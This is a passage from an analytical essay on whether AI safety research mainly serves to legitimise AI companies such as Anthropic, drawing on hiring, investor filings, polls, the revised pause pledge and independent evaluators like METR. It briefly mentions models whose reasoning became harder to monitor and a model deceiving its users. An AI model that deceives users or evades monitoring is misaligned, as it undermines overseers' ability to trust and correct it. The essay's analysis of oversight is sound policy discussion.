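Zarkesh's own career is good evidence that a reputation for safety attracts staff. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 largely because he believed its leaders understood the danger and would make sacrifices to avoid it. He then worked on training models to operate computers, and later led a team that built internal research tools, so a reputation for safety had helped Anthropic hire someone who worked on making models more capable. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked on capabilities, in the first stage of training.

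How much a company's reputation affects the race depends on where the people it attracts would otherwise have worked. Suppose Anthropic's reputation attracts 100 capabilities researchers, 80 of whom would otherwise have worked for OpenAI or Google. The reputation then adds only 20 people to the industry's capabilities work. The other 80 affect which company leads more than how fast the industry moves.

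Hiring people who worry about AI also produces critics with inside knowledge. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon told Axios he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. A company whose staff had never cared about the risks would probably have fewer such resignations. But Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic, and he did not see how much he had rationalised his work until he had left.

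None of this shows that research papers attracted recruits. Zarkesh mentions Anthropic's founding purpose and his high opinion of its leaders, but a company could have such a purpose and respected leaders without publishing much research.

Evidence about customers is weaker. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". In an investment pitch, Inter Capital credits published safety research and Anthropic's legal structure with making the company the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare. The pitch is meant to sell shares and includes no test of this claim. Inter Capital also reports that Claude handles 42% to 54% of companies' AI coding, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's models, but the simplest explanation is that programmers like how well Claude writes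 code.

Anthropic presents itself to investors as a safety company. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, says that the company's status as a public benefit corporation fits its commitment to safety. Such a corporation must balance profit against other people's interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, although the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In November the company raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest share offering in history.

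Even a weak effect could matter with sums this large. Suppose that a reputation for responsibility accounted for 10% of the money, and that safety research accounted for a fifth of that reputation. Research would then have brought in 2% of the money, or about $1.6 billion. Investors might otherwise have put most of that into another AI company, but the rest could still exceed the budget of many independent safety groups.

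However, investors may not value safety so highly. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so that Anthropic sounds like a normal business. The filing does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a company has a legal reason to disclose whatever might hurt its investors. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. They funded it anyway, as we would expect if its safety work had reassured them, but equally if they had ignored the warnings and expected large profits.

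### The public and the politicians

Polling suggests that safety research has not reassured the American public. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September 2026 and had a margin of error of three points.

| Reuters/Ipsos poll, September 2026 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% |
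| Think it more important to develop AI safely than for the US to stay ahead | 73% |
| Think it more important for the US to stay ahead | 23% |
| Think slowing AI development would be good | 55% |
| Think slowing it would be bad | 13% |
| Think AI is having a negative effect on society | 39% |
| Think AI is having a positive effect | 11% |

Most respondents also wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards. About 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. Since 73% worried that the companies were doing too little, at least 42% of the sample (73 + 69 − 100) had heard about these calls and were still worried.

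The poll cannot show what people would have thought if safety research did not exist. Perhaps 85% would have been worried. It also took place less than two weeks after Coxon's resignation, and the announcement had been viewed more than a hundred million times, so some of the worry may have been temporary. The share who saw a negative effect on society was the highest since March, but chance could explain its rise from 36% in August to 39%.

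Despite strong public demand, there was still very little federal regulation by then. One reason is that the people in power did not believe in the danger. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Safety research cannot have reassured a politician who never believed AI was dangerous.

Reassurance better explains voluntary agreements. In late September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A government could treat such pledges as a reason to put off legislation. If so, the evaluators' work might do harm by making a weak agreement look strong.

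Amodei has at least argued against stopping at voluntary measures. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, summarises his proposals of 30 November for a federal law, which include risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He wants the law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Such a law would restrain Anthropic as well as its competitors. But Zarkesh warns that every company will tend to prefer rules that suit it, and that Anthropic may struggle to separate its principled objections from its competitive ones. Petti would add that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones.

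### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's reputation rested on promises as well as research, and in February 2026 it weakened one of the most important. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) says Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. Axios said the change narrowed the conditions for delay. Anthropic now promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to the wording that Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* reproduces from Axios.

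Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic still promised to delay if it had a significant lead, but no longer if the race was close, which is when the pressure to take risks is greatest. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the new promise will seldom apply.

In November, however, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although no competitor had agreed to do the same. The delay was meant to give it time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model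 that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It notes that Anthropic described the delay to investors in October as a business risk, and to the public in November as an example of good conduct. The share price rose by about 7% on the day of the second announcement, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day. The post accepts that something was probably postponed, since a company can face serious legal trouble for a false statement to investors.

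The legitimacy argument is a stronger objection to companies' promises than to their research. Anyone who trusted Anthropic because of its old pledge learned in February that the company could change it. But other people can still use and check a research finding after the company changes its policy.

### Sincerity and the backlash

In an essay, Alexander responds to people who consider the talk of extinction a corporate plot. Some think companies exaggerate the danger to advertise how powerful their products are. Others think the companies want to distract from present harms or persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. Alexander rejects all of these stories, arguing that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the people who now run the companies gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

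His history of Amodei's opinions makes a plot very hard to believe. His point about independent experts is also persuasive, although he overstates it when he says that Geoffrey Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the people who warn of extinction are sincere.

But research can improve a company's image whatever its staff intended, so the legitimacy argument does not require anybody to be dishonest. Zarkesh thinks sincerity can even make things worse, because people who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so to compromise on safety. He found it very hard to consider that work he had been proud of might have done harm.

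Public criticism of safety advocates became much louder in the autumn of 2026. Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Amodei published his first essay on slowing development four days after the resignation. Johnston then saw a sudden campaign on Twitter, where critics called safety advocates doomers, woke or members of a cult.

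To find out who was behind the criticism, Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that promoted it, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, one of which targeted METR. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or groups that campaign against regulation, such as Leading the Future. Others had no known connection to the industry, and a few were on the political left.

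Johnston's findings are useful, but he looked for accounts that spread the criticism, so his sample can't show how common it is among the public. Shared interests do not prove coordination, and he admits that well-funded groups also promote the opposite message. The argument that safety rules would protect large companies can also be right even if people with bad motives repeat it, regardless of who funds Leading the Future.

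The backlash counts against the theory that safety research protects the industry from regulation. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, funded by venture capitalists and AI executives, says it has raised more than $75 million. If these people thought safety research kept regulators away, they would have little reason to oppose the organisations that do it. They seem to expect it to lead to regulation. But AI companies do not all have the same interests, and rules that cost an investor in small companies a lot of money might benefit Anthropic or OpenAI.

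### Research and the activities around it

Many complaints about "safety" are about public warnings, lobbying or marketing rather than research. A researcher may discover that a model deceives its users, a colleague may warn the public about it, a lobbyist may use the warning to argue for a law, and a salesperson may tell customers that no other company takes the problem seriously. These activities affect a company's standing differently.

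| Activity | Example from 2026 | How it could help the company | How it could hurt the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI's tests of how easily people can monitor GPT-6 Astra | Suggests that the company looks for faults | Gives critics evidence of the faults |
| Public warnings | Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction | Makes the product sound powerful | Increases demands for a halt |
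| Lobbying | Amodei's proposals for federal law | Could handicap competitors | Could impose costs on the company |
| Marketing | Inter Capital's claim about regulated industries | Attracts customers and investors | Little, unless someone disproves the claim |

Of the four, only marketing is meant solely to improve the company's position. It can also misuse honest research, for example by presenting a more capable model as a safer one. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, criticised this practice. The remedy is to correct the claim rather than stop the research, because without the research nobody could check the company's marketing claims.

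Public warnings about AI can also promote the company that issues them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei opens by asserting, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and he offers Anthropic's choices as an example. A reader could easily conclude that the answer to dangerous AI is to buy from a careful company.

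Much of the evidence against AI companies comes from their own research. Tom's Hardware cited OpenAI's results on Astra, including the finding that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, in an article about why companies should not set their own rules. Outsiders learned about this summer's testing incidents largely from the companies involved and the investigators they let in. Without the companies' safety research, critics would have had to rely much more on general arguments.

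A weakness of this reply is that publishing a fault may make a company seem more trustworthy, and readers may then assume that it has published all of its faults. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on who controls publication.

### Funding, publication and independence

Suppose researchers review a company's models ten times and find serious faults in five of the reviews. If the company blocks publication of three of those five, the public sees seven reviews, of which two (29%) found serious faults. Even if every published report were accurate, the public would think the company safer than it is.

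Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators range from this situation to something much better. Amodei promised in September to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels:

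- At the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity group SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission.
- METR, alone at the highest level, has six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand that METR remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. This also partly answers Tech Trenches, since people with this much access could probably find out whether Anthropic had really postponed its training run.

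Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies also matter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies. But Anthropic also lists the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint project on safeguards. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend on it financially. A partner in a project of that size would find it difficult to publish a damaging report, even if it had every right to.

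Independent evaluators can still fail because they have too few staff. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but banks get whole teams of examiners. Krell would still rather have six people than none, and thinks people should treat the arrangement as a pilot. OpenAI had not presented its own plan by mid-October.

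METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research was more alarming than the company's own estimate. This is encouraging, because a company that wanted only a good reputation would not choose an evaluator likely to give a worse assessment than its own. Where outsiders can publish bad news, any trust Anthropic gains from their work is at least partly deserved, and customers do no harm by preferring a company that really is safer. The legitimacy argument is much stronger against research that a company pays for, selects and can suppress.

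Independent evaluation does not satisfy people who want nobody to build superintelligence. They think an honest report could still do harm, by making the race look acceptable, if it found that Anthropic manages its risks better than its competitors do. Even if METR publishes what it finds, Anthropic still decides whether to train the next model.
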